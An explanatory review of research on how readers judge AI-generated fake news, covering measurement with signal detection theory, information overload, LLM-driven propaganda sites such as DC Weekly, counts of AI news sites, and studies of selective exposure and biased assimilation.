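# How information overload, selective exposure and prior opinion shape readers' judgements of AI-generated fake news

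## AI-generated fake news and how readers' judgements are measured

AI-generated fake news is false content in the form of news that a generative AI model wholly or largely wrote or illustrated. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Much of the research on readers uses text from large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which write in response to a typed request. Forged news is much older than this software, which mostly changed the effort needed to make it. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, point to scale, speed and ease of use, since a person without special skills can produce dozens of false items about one story, each in seconds, while a human forger has to write and edit. To get ten false claims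 about the pandemic for their own experiment, they gave GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction: "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks."

Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have tested how AI-generated fake news affects readers. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as fake news, which question they asked readers and how they scored the answers.

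### What counts as AI-generated fake news

Studies often start from a definition of fake news that predates the current models. In *The science of fake news*, Lazer and colleagues (2018) defined it as made-up information that looks like the output of the news media but differs from it in "organizational process or intent". The organisational process is a newsroom's checking and editing, which forgers skip. Bashardoust and colleagues apply this definition to machine-written items. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower one, in which AI-generated fake news is political disinformation (falsehood spread on purpose) in the form of a news headline and image. It reserves the word misinformation for falsehood without that purpose. Purpose matters a good deal for law and blame, but less for the study of readers, who cannot see it and face the same task whether the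 maker of a false headline lied or made a mistake.

News written by a machine can be true, as when a newspaper uses a model to shorten an accurate agency report. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) therefore classifies news by both origin (human or machine) and veracity (real or fake), which separates AI-assisted journalism from AI-generated fake news. If experimenters offer only "real" and "fake" as answers, a participant who takes "fake" to mean "made by a machine" will reject a true story that a model paraphrased, and the experimenters will record that the participant misjudged whether the story was true.

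Chen and Shu (2023), in *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, divide the false output of language models by intent. Unintentional output consists mainly of hallucinations, which are untrue statements that a model produces without being asked to. Intentional output comes from users who prompt a model for fake news, rumours or propaganda. However, the survey *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024) equates "AI-generated misinformation" with hallucinations, so two papers that use the phrase may have different subjects. A court case that a chatbot invents in reply to a user's question is an error, but it does not look like news. If a website then publishes the case as a news report, it counts as AI-generated fake news, even though nobody set out to deceive readers.

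### Belief, sharing, authorship and trust

Researchers put at least four different questions to readers, and an answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

Belief is the simplest measure. Participants rate how accurate they think the claim in a headline is, often on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Tulin and colleagues instead asked a yes-or-no question, "Did the depicted event ever occur?" They chose this wording so that an AI-generated image of a real event could still count as true.

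Willingness to share is measured separately from belief because people share things they doubt, sometimes because they are not thinking about accuracy. Bashardoust and colleagues questioned 988 Americans and found a correlation of only 0.162 between the two, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Willingness to share also measures stated intentions rather than actual sharing.

Judging whether a machine wrote a text is separate from judging whether the text is true. Loth and colleagues gave participants one slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", a second from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and a third for familiarity with the topic. A reader can therefore recognise a story as machine-written and still believe it, or think a person wrote it and reject it.

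General trust in news is an attitude to outlets or to journalism as a whole, rather than to any particular item. Researchers sometimes infer it from judgements of single headlines. Tulin and colleagues treat a rise in "fake" answers as a sign that trust in online information may be eroding, but they recorded eight yes-or-no judgements per person. The inference is plausible, though someone may call more headlines false in a test and keep the same confidence in their usual newspaper.

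### The standard headline experiment

Most of what researchers know about belief in false news comes from variants of one experimental design. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pools 67 articles that use this design, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries.

In a typical study, researchers take false headlines from a fact-checking site such as Snopes and true ones from mainstream outlets of about the same date. They present each one as a Facebook-style post, with a picture, the headline and perhaps an opening sentence and a source, or show only the headline. Each participant then rates true and false items in random order, usually online and usually without being told the right answers during the task. The average participant in Pfänder and Altay's collection rated about 20 items. In a widely used data set by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David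 Rand, 2,644 people judged the accuracy of 12 reliable and 12 misleading headlines and then said whether they would share them (yes, maybe or no). *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) reuses this data set.

To study generative AI, researchers replace some or all of the false items with a model's output. Tulin and colleagues showed participants four genuine items and four false ones made with AI tools. Because every false item was AI-made, a participant who noticed something odd about the pictures would have scored as a good judge of truth. Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere avoided this overlap. Their experiment, which RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere* (2026) summarises, ran in 27 European countries and used eight headlines on the war in Ukraine, four by AI and four by people, evenly split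 between real and fake.

The choice of headlines is the weak point of the design. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, warn that researchers' own biases can easily affect which items they choose. They advise testing the items on other people first, as they did with 224 headlines. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) used 20 true and 20 false headlines from a pool of 317 political stories, chosen with such a pretest to balance partisanship, sensationalism, familiarity and other qualities. Familiarity needs balancing because a claim seems truer to people who have met it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Tulin and colleagues pretested 19 items on 53 people, partly to avoid ones that nearly everybody would judge the same way.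 Pretesting is sensible, but selecting items this way means that the researchers partly decide how hard the test will be. A score of 70% correct in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge the news they meet at home. Comparisons between groups that rated the same items are more reliable.

The test also differs from ordinary reading in other ways. Typically half the items are false, whereas estimates that Tulin and colleagues cite suggest that the great majority of the news in an average person's diet is accurate. Riccardo Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* describes a laboratory experiment in Rome that came slightly closer to this balance, with seven true and three false items per round. Asking about accuracy may itself make people more wary. And because participants rate whatever the experimenter assigns, the usual design cannot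 measure selective exposure, the tendency to choose to read information that agrees with one's opinions.

### Discernment and response bias

A reader who sorts headlines into true and false can make two kinds of error, accepting a false one (a false positive) or rejecting a true one (a false negative). Discernment is the ability to tell true news from false, which researchers measure by how much more often a reader believes true items than false ones. Response bias is a tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the item. Both affect the number of errors, and researchers cannot separate them by counting only one type of error, because a reader who rejects every item makes no false positives but shows no discernment.

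Signal detection theory separates the two. It comes from research on perception, where psychologists wanted to know how well people pick out a faint signal from noise, and Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out how to apply it to headlines. True news takes the part of the signal. Accepting a true item is a hit and rejecting it a miss; accepting a false item is a false alarm and rejecting it a correct rejection. H is the hit rate, the share of true items that the reader accepts. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of false items that the reader accepts. (Manghi's false-positive figures are shares of all decisions, so with three false items in ten they cannot exceed 30%, while FA can reach 100%.)

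The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less true, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for the true items and one, usually lower on the scale, for the false. The curves overlap, so some false items seem truer than some true ones. The reader sets a threshold somewhere on the scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Two numbers then describe the reader:

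d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When it is 0, the reader cannot tell true from false. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reader leans towards answering "false" when c is positive and "true" when it is negative.

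Suppose two readers each judge 10 true and 10 false items.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False items accepted | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct answers | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(FA) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| c | about −0.29 | about +0.29 |

Reader B believed half as many false items as reader A, so a researcher who showed only false news would call B the better judge. But B also rejected four true items where A rejected two, which makes B more sceptical and no more discerning. Tests of warnings or media literacy lessons can mislead in the same way. If a lesson makes readers like A respond like B, it halves their belief in fake news without making them better at telling it from the truth. Bashardoust and colleagues showed only false items, so their data cannot be used to calculate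 either discernment (d′) or response bias (c).

Many papers use a simpler score, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. For A that is 0.8 − 0.4 and for B 0.6 − 0.2, so both get 0.4. Pfänder and Altay had to use this score because they mostly had averages and no individual answers. They measured bias similarly, as the error on true items minus the error on false ones (−0.2 for A, +0.2 for B). The simpler score and d′ usually agree but can differ near the ends of the scale. A third reader who accepted 9 true and 5 false items would also be right 14 times and score 0.4, but would have a d′ of about 1.28.

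Two technical choices affect how comparable published figures are. A reader who judges every item correctly has an infinite d′, so researchers adjust rates of 0 and 1 slightly, and the size of the adjustment matters when there are few items. Tulin and colleagues moved these rates by 0.01, which gives a perfect reader of their eight items a d′ of 4.65. A rule that Batailler and colleagues cite moves them by 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that type, and would give the same reader a d′ of 2.30. The sign convention for c also varies. In Tulin and colleagues' figures, a negative value means a leaning towards "fake".

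### How opinion enters the score

Congruent news would, if true, support the reader's existing opinion, and incongruent news would count against it. According to Pfänder and Altay, researchers usually establish each headline's political slant in a pretest and then compare it with the participant's own side, so that a pro-Republican item is congruent for a Republican and incongruent for a Democrat. Manghi measured congruence more finely. He asked for opinions on separate issues from 0 to 10, rescaled them to run from −1 to +1, and multiplied the result by +1 or −1 according to the side the claim would help. Someone who answers 8 on restricting immigration has a position of 0.6, so a story about excessive migration scores +0.6 (congruent) and a story favouring open borders scores −0.6 (incongruent). He coded each claim by what believing it would imply politically, regardless of its tone.

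Researchers can then calculate c separately for each person's congruent and incongruent items. If opinion sways the verdict, the threshold will be lower for congruent items than for incongruent ones. For a reader who judges 20 congruent items as A did and 20 incongruent items as B did, the two values of c are −0.29 and +0.29, a gap of about 0.59, while d′ is the same for both sets. Pooling all 40 answers gives a c of exactly 0, and the reader looks even-handed because credulity towards one side cancels suspicion of the other.

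Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, call this gap myside bias and list it as one of three reasons why people accept false claims, along with low sensitivity to truth and a low general threshold. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) keep the same three factors in their review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*. Motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, would produce this gap, but the gap would also appear if readers simply found a claim more plausible when it fit what they already believed.

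### Four views of why readers go wrong

Researchers disagree about why readers misjudge fake news and how much it matters. Some blame the volume of false content from generative AI. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes this content as overwhelming fact-checkers, and it may also leave readers unsure what to believe and with information overload, in which more arrives than a person can process in the time available. Others blame readers' opinions, which act through selective exposure and through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and recall information so that it supports what one already believes. Still others argue that readers err mostly because they do not stop to think. If so, an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether news is accurate, should help. Sceptics of the general alarm, cited by Tulin and colleagues, reply that people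 meet false news less often than is commonly assumed and that AI is unlikely to make the problem much worse.

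## The view that too much content leaves readers unsure

Generative AI has made news-like text very cheap to produce, while readers have no more time than before. As the supply grows, readers can check a smaller share of it and must judge the rest by outward signs, such as whether the claim sounds familiar, whether several sites carry it and whether the publisher looks respectable. People who blame volume for readers' uncertainty argue that AI output also makes these signs less reliable. Even careful readers with no political stake in a story would then misjudge it or give up trying to find out whether it is true.

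### Scarce attention

In 1971 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information leaves them short of attention. He was writing about organisations, and thought an information system would reduce the demands on their attention only if it took in more information than it put out. A language model that turns a one-sentence prompt into a full article puts out more than it takes in.

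In 2004, Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis reviewed later research on information overload in management, accounting and marketing. The quality of decisions follows an inverted U, rising with more information up to a point and then falling. Past that point, people also lose track of priorities and recall earlier information less well. Much of this research was on managers or shoppers, whose information was meant to help them decide, whereas some of what news readers see is meant to mislead them. The curve gives a reason to expect that volume harms judgements of news, but only experiments on haste and volume can show whether it does.

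In *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies*, Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to health news. They argue that overloaded people rely on mental shortcuts and may stop engaging critically with information altogether, which they call analysis paralysis. In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth and colleagues add the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara's economic argument that discounting all digital evidence becomes rational if checking an item costs far more than generating one and fakes look like the real thing. Both papers make arguments without measuring readers.

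The more stories readers see, the smaller the share they can check in a fixed amount of time. A hypothetical reader who has half an hour for news and needs five minutes to check a story can check six. That is a fifth of the stories if she sees 30, but only a twentieth if she sees 120. She might believe more of the other 114, reject more of them or decline to judge, and she would be unsure only in the last case.

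### Speed

Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing blogs, memes, comments and posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that they published almost 1,000 pieces a week at their height, which is about two and a half per person.

The best evidence of what AI adds to such an operation comes from the website DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little besides the name of the source. Then they began using a language model to rewrite articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) dated the switch to 20 September from notes that the model had left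 in the text and the operators had forgotten to delete, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3. They collected the 22,889 articles that the site had posted between April and November.

After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in the site's busier months. Wack and colleagues left out a lull just before the switch; including it would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time. The articles also became more varied. An index of how widely the average article spread over different topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The index describes the mix within articles more than the range of the whole site, but the operators had also begun to draw on more kinds of sources, including Fox News and Russian-language state media. They no longer needed to find articles that already had the right slant, since the model could add it.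 Some of the leftover notes described articles as critical of US support for Ukraine or favourable to Donald Trump.

AI helped the site's operators publish more, with no clear sign that the articles became more or less persuasive. Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it on 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

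The 2.4 should not be read as growth in lies, however, because most of the articles were slanted versions of reports from elsewhere. They probably helped make the site look like a working newspaper, and the campaign used that appearance to pass off over a dozen invented stories, such as one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A reader who checked a few of the site's articles could easily have landed on ones with a factual basis.

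The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, according to its review *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*. That is about two a day, compared with roughly 94 articles a day on DC Weekly alone. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of DC Weekly's articles did not call for a fact check and one check can answer many copies of a claim. Still, unlike a forger, a fact-checker has to establish what happened.

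Readers can also look a story up themselves, as many media literacy guides recommend. Aslett, Godel and colleagues, in *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, tested this advice on popular articles less than 48 hours old. Encouraging people to search online made them 7.1 percentage points more likely to rate a true article as true, but also 5.9 points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The share who correctly called the false or misleading articles false did not change, so the extra people who believed them must have come mostly from those who would otherwise have been undecided.

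Aslett and colleagues suspect that a search soon after publication mainly turns up other unreliable sites with the same story, because fact checks appear later. They did not measure the delay or look at what people found, so this remains a guess. If they are right, AI should make the problem worse by making stories easier to rewrite. Political loyalty does not seem to explain the result. Searching raised belief in false articles by 9 points among people whose politics the article suited and by 12 points among those whose politics it did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The finding conflicts in one respect with the view that too much content leaves readers unsure, because the extra information left readers less unsure and more often wrong.

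### One claim in many wordings

The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, since a claim may be familiar from several good sources. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that the effect occurs whether a claim is reworded or repeated exactly. It is strongest when people do not already know whether the claim is true, and larger when the repetitions are spread over time. Repetition also makes a claim seem more widely accepted, even when every repetition comes from the same source.

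Readers who see a propagandist's sentence posted again and again may recognise a campaign and resist it. Rewording each post used to take work, but a language model can now do it with almost no effort from the propagandist. Loth and colleagues fear that coordinated AI content will produce a "synthetic consensus", in which fake outlets and accounts appear to agree independently.

Dash and colleagues tested this idea on 1,200 Americans. They took copied posts from two real campaigns, #StopTheSteal about the 2020 US election and #Plandemic about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT paraphrase each post ten times. The paraphrases used a 44% more varied vocabulary than the originals but kept almost the same meaning. Participants then saw ten posts, seven of which repeated the campaign's message, either word for word or in paraphrase. A control group saw other material.

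Dash and colleagues found that neither identical nor paraphrased posts significantly raised belief in the exact claim, a related claim or the broader story across the whole sample. Paraphrased posts did raise people's estimates of how many others accepted the broader story. Identical posts had no significant effect on these estimates, but the two kinds of post did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that rewording works better than copying. Identical posts made people less willing to share than the control group was, but paraphrased posts did not.

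This is fairly weak support for the strong version of the argument, but some features of the experiment made an effect harder to find. The claims were already notorious when the experiment took place in 2024, and belief in the exact claims averaged only 2.48 on a six-point scale. Participants saw the repetitions in one sitting and did not rate new and repeated claims side by side, which is how the illusory truth effect usually shows up. Two exploratory results fit the theory better. The rise in perceived consensus was larger among people less familiar with the topic, and paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans, who already believed it more, than among Democrats. The result for Republicans only just reached significance (P = 0.046), and prior opinion explains it at least as well as volume does.

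### Anonymity and the source of a story

Readers also judge a story by who published it. DC Weekly used a professional website template and fictional journalists. After the BBC exposed it, the campaign behind it soon launched similar sites that posed as newspapers from other American cities. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, notes that AI content farms tend to have generic names such as Times Business News. Readers cannot tell from such a name who is responsible for the site.

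Even an established name can mislead readers. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought ailing news sites and filled them with AI-generated content, until it halted publication after an investigation by the magazine Futurism. Regular readers had good reason to trust these sites until the owner changed. Hidden ownership can also mislead chatbots. Before the 2026 midterm elections, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

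Researchers disagree about how much readers' judgement suffers when they don't know an article's source. Aslett and colleagues showed people the same new articles with and without the source. When people could read the full article, seeing a low-quality source made them 7 percentage points less likely to rate it as true, and seeing a mainstream source made them 4.3 points more likely to do so. When people saw only the headline and opening sentence, a low-quality source still made them 6 points less likely to rate the article as true, but a mainstream source made no significant difference. If these figures carry over to AI content farms, hiding a low-quality source would make readers 6 or 7 points more likely to rate an article as true, and passing as a mainstream source would perhaps add a few more points.

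Other researchers, including Dias, Pennycook and Rand in 2020 and Jakesch and colleagues in 2019, found no effect of the source. Aslett and colleagues think this is because earlier experiments mostly showed people a name or a logo, whereas they sent people to the actual website, where the design and advertisements also gave clues. This can be only part of the explanation, because in their own results a low-quality source mattered almost as much with a headline as with the whole site.

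A publisher's name might also add little because dubious publishers tend to print implausible headlines, so readers already get most of the warning from the headline. In that case, names would matter more if AI made the text on bad sites look like that on good ones. Readers do seem to use the text. When no source was shown, 50.6% of judgements based on only the headline and opening were correct, and access to the full article raised that by 9 percentage points. A language model removes some of the clues in an article, such as grammatical errors. Others, such as the lack of a credible outside expert, are harder to hide, though a model can invent a quotation.

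### How much AI-generated news there is

NewsGuard publishes the best-known count of AI-written news sites. In April 2023 its analysts identified 49 sites that AI had entirely or mostly written, according to *The rise of AI generated news websites* from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gives a total of 1,121 for November 2024. The total was 3,006 by 12 March 2026 and was unchanged when Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues updated NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, five days later.

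NewsGuard's counts from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable because its method changed. In 2023 its analysts searched for stock phrases that chatbots produce, which would find only sites that had carelessly left them in. By 2026 they were using detection software from Pangram Labs and confirming its results by hand. NewsGuard put the growth in March 2026 at 300 to 500 sites a month, but the totals imply an average of only about 118 a month since November 2024. Either growth had sped up a great deal or the new software was finding sites that the old method had missed, and probably both happened. NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers and technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

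A site qualifies for the list if AI produces a substantial part of its content, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. The list is therefore not a count of fake news sites. Some listed sites do spread falsehoods. One, News 24, falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship, although Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard has also linked 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian operation. Others may publish mostly accurate rewrites of others' journalism.

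The true number of sites could be much higher. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, and that fewer than 300 operators run most AI news sites. If so, a reader who finds the same story on five of them may well have found only one source. That matters more for the argument about repetition than the total number of sites does.

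Fact-checkers' figures are a closer measure of false content. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact suspected AI use in the content of four fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of what the charity checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). The European counts changed less. EDMO (2025), the European Digital Media Observatory, counted 205 articles about AI-generated disinformation among 1,486 fact checks in November 2025, a record 14%. For February 2026, EDMO (2026) counted 211 among 1,253, or 17%. The share rose mainly because there were fewer fact checks in total.

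These percentages describe what fact-checkers choose to examine, much of it video and images, so they don't measure what share of all news is false. If forgers switch from writing lies themselves to generating them with AI, the AI share rises even though readers face no more falsehood than before. Gulf Today also reports Full Fact's warning that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items and judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, but found that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. The 112 items were examples, not a representative sample.

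The software that ranks news also affects what readers see. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, using the Twitter records of 5,000 users and celebrity stories that fact-checkers had already classified as real or fake. Two language models generated about 56,000 new items from these stories. They paraphrased the real stories, and for each fake one they wrote a paraphrase, a version meant to be more convincing, and a new article based on the title and a few sentences. Hu and colleagues then used two standard recommendation models to rank equal numbers of real and fake items for each user.

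With only human-written news, one of the recommenders gave 56.6% of the top five places to real stories. Adding generated items reduced the lead of real news in every combination Hu and colleagues tried. In the worst case, where the model Llama 3.1 had rewritten the fakes to be more convincing, real news got 49.8% of the top places. When the recommenders' training data also included generated items, fake news could overtake real news by a clear margin. Hu and colleagues think this happens because recommenders of this kind contain a language model, which favours text it can easily predict, and the generated fakes were more predictable than the generated real stories.

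The comparison is a little unfair to real news, since the models only paraphrased real stories but were free to improve the fakes. Even when they only paraphrased both, the share of real news in the top five fell from 56.6% to 53.2%. A larger limitation is that the users were simulated. They did not get bored or distrust a site, and no platform removed anything. The simulation shows one way a larger supply could worsen the mix of news that readers see, but not how far this happens on real platforms.

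### The arithmetic of uncertainty

The mix matters because it determines how often a reader's beliefs are wrong, even if her skill stays the same. Take a reader who accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones, as reader A did in the earlier example. Suppose she sees 1,000 items, of which 50 are false. She accepts 760 true items and 20 false ones, so 2.6% of what she accepts is false. If 200 of the 1,000 are false, she accepts 640 true items and 80 false ones, and the figure is 11.1%. In general, if p is the false share of the supply,

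false share of accepted items = p × FA / [p × FA + (1 − p) × H]

where H and FA are, as before, the shares of true and false items that she accepts. Reader B, who was equally discerning but more sceptical, accepted 60% of true items and 20% of false ones.

| False share of the supply | False share of what A accepts | False share of what B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
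| 20% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

B's beliefs are more reliable than A's in every row, but B also rejects twice as much true news. A reader who relies on scepticism alone has to reject a lot of true news. If the false share of news rose from 5% to 20% and A did not become more discerning, she would have to raise her threshold until she accepted only about 14% of true items to bring the false share of her beliefs back to 2.6%.

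It is uncertain whether AI could cause such a rise. Bandeira and colleagues cite estimates that false information makes up between 5% and 25% of the information environment, a range too wide to reveal a trend. The false news a reader meets would have to grow almost fivefold for its share to rise from 5% to 20% while the amount of true news stayed the same. If it grew 2.4 times, as the output of DC Weekly did, its share would reach about 11%, and 5.9% of what A accepts would be false. Generative AI also makes accurate text cheaper to produce, which would hold the false share down. Researchers who think fake news reaches few people would start from a figure well below 5%.

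This arithmetic does not involve information overload. A's error rate rises with the share of false news even if she has unlimited time for every item. More news with the same proportions of true and false stories would strain her attention without changing any number in the table. A finding that people hold more false beliefs than they used to therefore does not show that the volume of news confused them. A still has good reason to be unsure, because she cannot observe p. Over the range that Bandeira and colleagues cite, between about one in 39 and one in seven of the stories she believes could be false, and she could not tell from the stories themselves which figure applied.

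## The view that readers believe what fits their opinions

Readers who cannot tell from a story whether it is false can still ask whether it fits what they already think. People who blame opinion for readers' mistakes argue that it affects both which stories readers open (selective exposure) and how they judge them (confirmation bias). Neither effect requires information overload. Someone who sees ten stories a day and has time to check them all could still make mistakes that favour their opinions. Psychologists have run experiments on these effects since the 1950s, so much of the evidence concerns speeches, policy arguments and research reports rather than false news.

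### Choosing what to read

The social psychologist Leon Festinger gave the standard explanation of selective exposure in 1957, in his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts at once. *Not for All the Tea in China!*, a paper on political ideology, uses the example of someone who likes smoking but knows that it causes cancer. He can quit, criticize the research, decide that he does not care much about living long, or stop reading about cancer. Festinger expected that people who had committed themselves to an opinion would often look for information that supported it and avoid information that did not.

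To test the theory, researchers usually ask people for an opinion or a decision, offer them a list of articles, half on each side, and count which ones they choose. In a 1961 experiment, mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more for a child's development, and most then chose to hear the speech that agreed with them. But the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that the laboratory results contradicted the theory about as often as they supported it. In one of their own experiments, people who had voted to convict a defendant preferred new information from the other side, by one standard deviation.

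Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 67 reports, with nearly 8,000 participants in 300 groups. The average preference for agreeable information was 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). They translate this into odds of 1.92 to 1, which means that a reader choosing between two articles, one on each side, would pick the agreeable one about 66% of the time. Albarracín saw some good news in this, telling the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

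The average combines results that differ widely between situations. The last column of this table shows some of Hart and colleagues' other results, converted in the same way.

| Situation | d | Agreeable article chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.36 | 66% |
| Political topics | 0.46 | 70% |
| Topic tied to the person's lasting values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Topic not tied to such values | 0.24 | 61% |
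| Supporting information came from experts | 0.41 | 68% |
| Supporting information came from novices or peers | 0.00 | 50% |
| Opposing information was more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

The preference reversed when the other side's arguments were more useful, for example because participants were about to debate an opponent. Only 11 groups were tested this way, but the result suggests that people can put up with disagreement when they have a reason to. Hart and colleagues conclude that the wish to defend one's opinion competes with the wish to be accurate and is usually stronger. Few people read the news to prepare for a debate, so ordinary reading may give them less reason to seek accuracy than these experiments did.

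*Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* reports that most people on each side of the debate over same-sex marriage chose not to hear from their opponents, even though this meant giving up a chance to win money. Habit alone does not easily explain that choice.

The main weakness of this evidence is its setting. Students made up 84% of Hart and colleagues' groups, and 86% of the groups took part in a laboratory. Relying on students may have made the preference look smaller than it is, since it was larger in the few groups that included other adults. Participants also knew that someone was recording their choices, and they typically chose from two articles on each side, unlike in a news feed. Records of what people read online are better evidence of how one-sided their reading is.

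### Selectivity without a choice

Freedman and Sears accepted that audiences hear mostly from their own side, but doubted that people bring this about by avoiding disagreement. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, they argued that education, occupation and social ties affect what information reaches a person, and that this information happens to suit her opinions. For example, a union member hears arguments for unions at work whether or not she would have chosen them. Freedman and Sears called this de facto selectivity. *Political Talk Preferences* (2018) draws the same distinction for conversation, since people who would happily talk to opponents may not know any.

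Laboratory experiments can measure only chosen selectivity, because the experimenter supplies equal amounts of information on both sides. Outside the laboratory, chosen selectivity is difficult to separate from the selectivity that comes from people's surroundings. Repetto and Albarracín (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, argue that each reinforces the other. Americans increasingly live among people of similar income, education and race, all of which correlate with political opinion, and they then choose and judge information in ways that preserve those opinions. Repetto and Albarracín cite a finding that liberals and conservatives share only 51% of the accounts they follow on social media. Either kind of selectivity could explain that figure, since people follow friends and local outlets as well as accounts they like for their politics.

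A study of German opinion during the refugee crisis, *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, suggests that people choose one-sided information. Their ideology predicted how one-sided their information was, but none of the media they used did.

If one-sided reading is mostly de facto, a platform could correct it by showing people more from the other side. That would work less well if readers choose to read one side, because many will scroll past whatever the platform adds.

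### Judging the same evidence differently

Opinion could still mislead readers who all saw the same news. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on this. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

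Students rated how well the researchers had done each study, from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the study that found deterrence −2.1 and the other −0.3. Both sides said reading the two studies had strengthened their original view, supporters by 1.5 points and opponents by 1.7.

Students in the experiment first saw only a card with a study's result, and at that stage supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving in the same direction. When the result showed deterrence, supporters moved 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty. After reading about the methods, the criticisms and the replies, opponents reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points against it. The details gave them something to find fault with, and a headline alone gives a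 hostile reader much less to criticise than a full article does.

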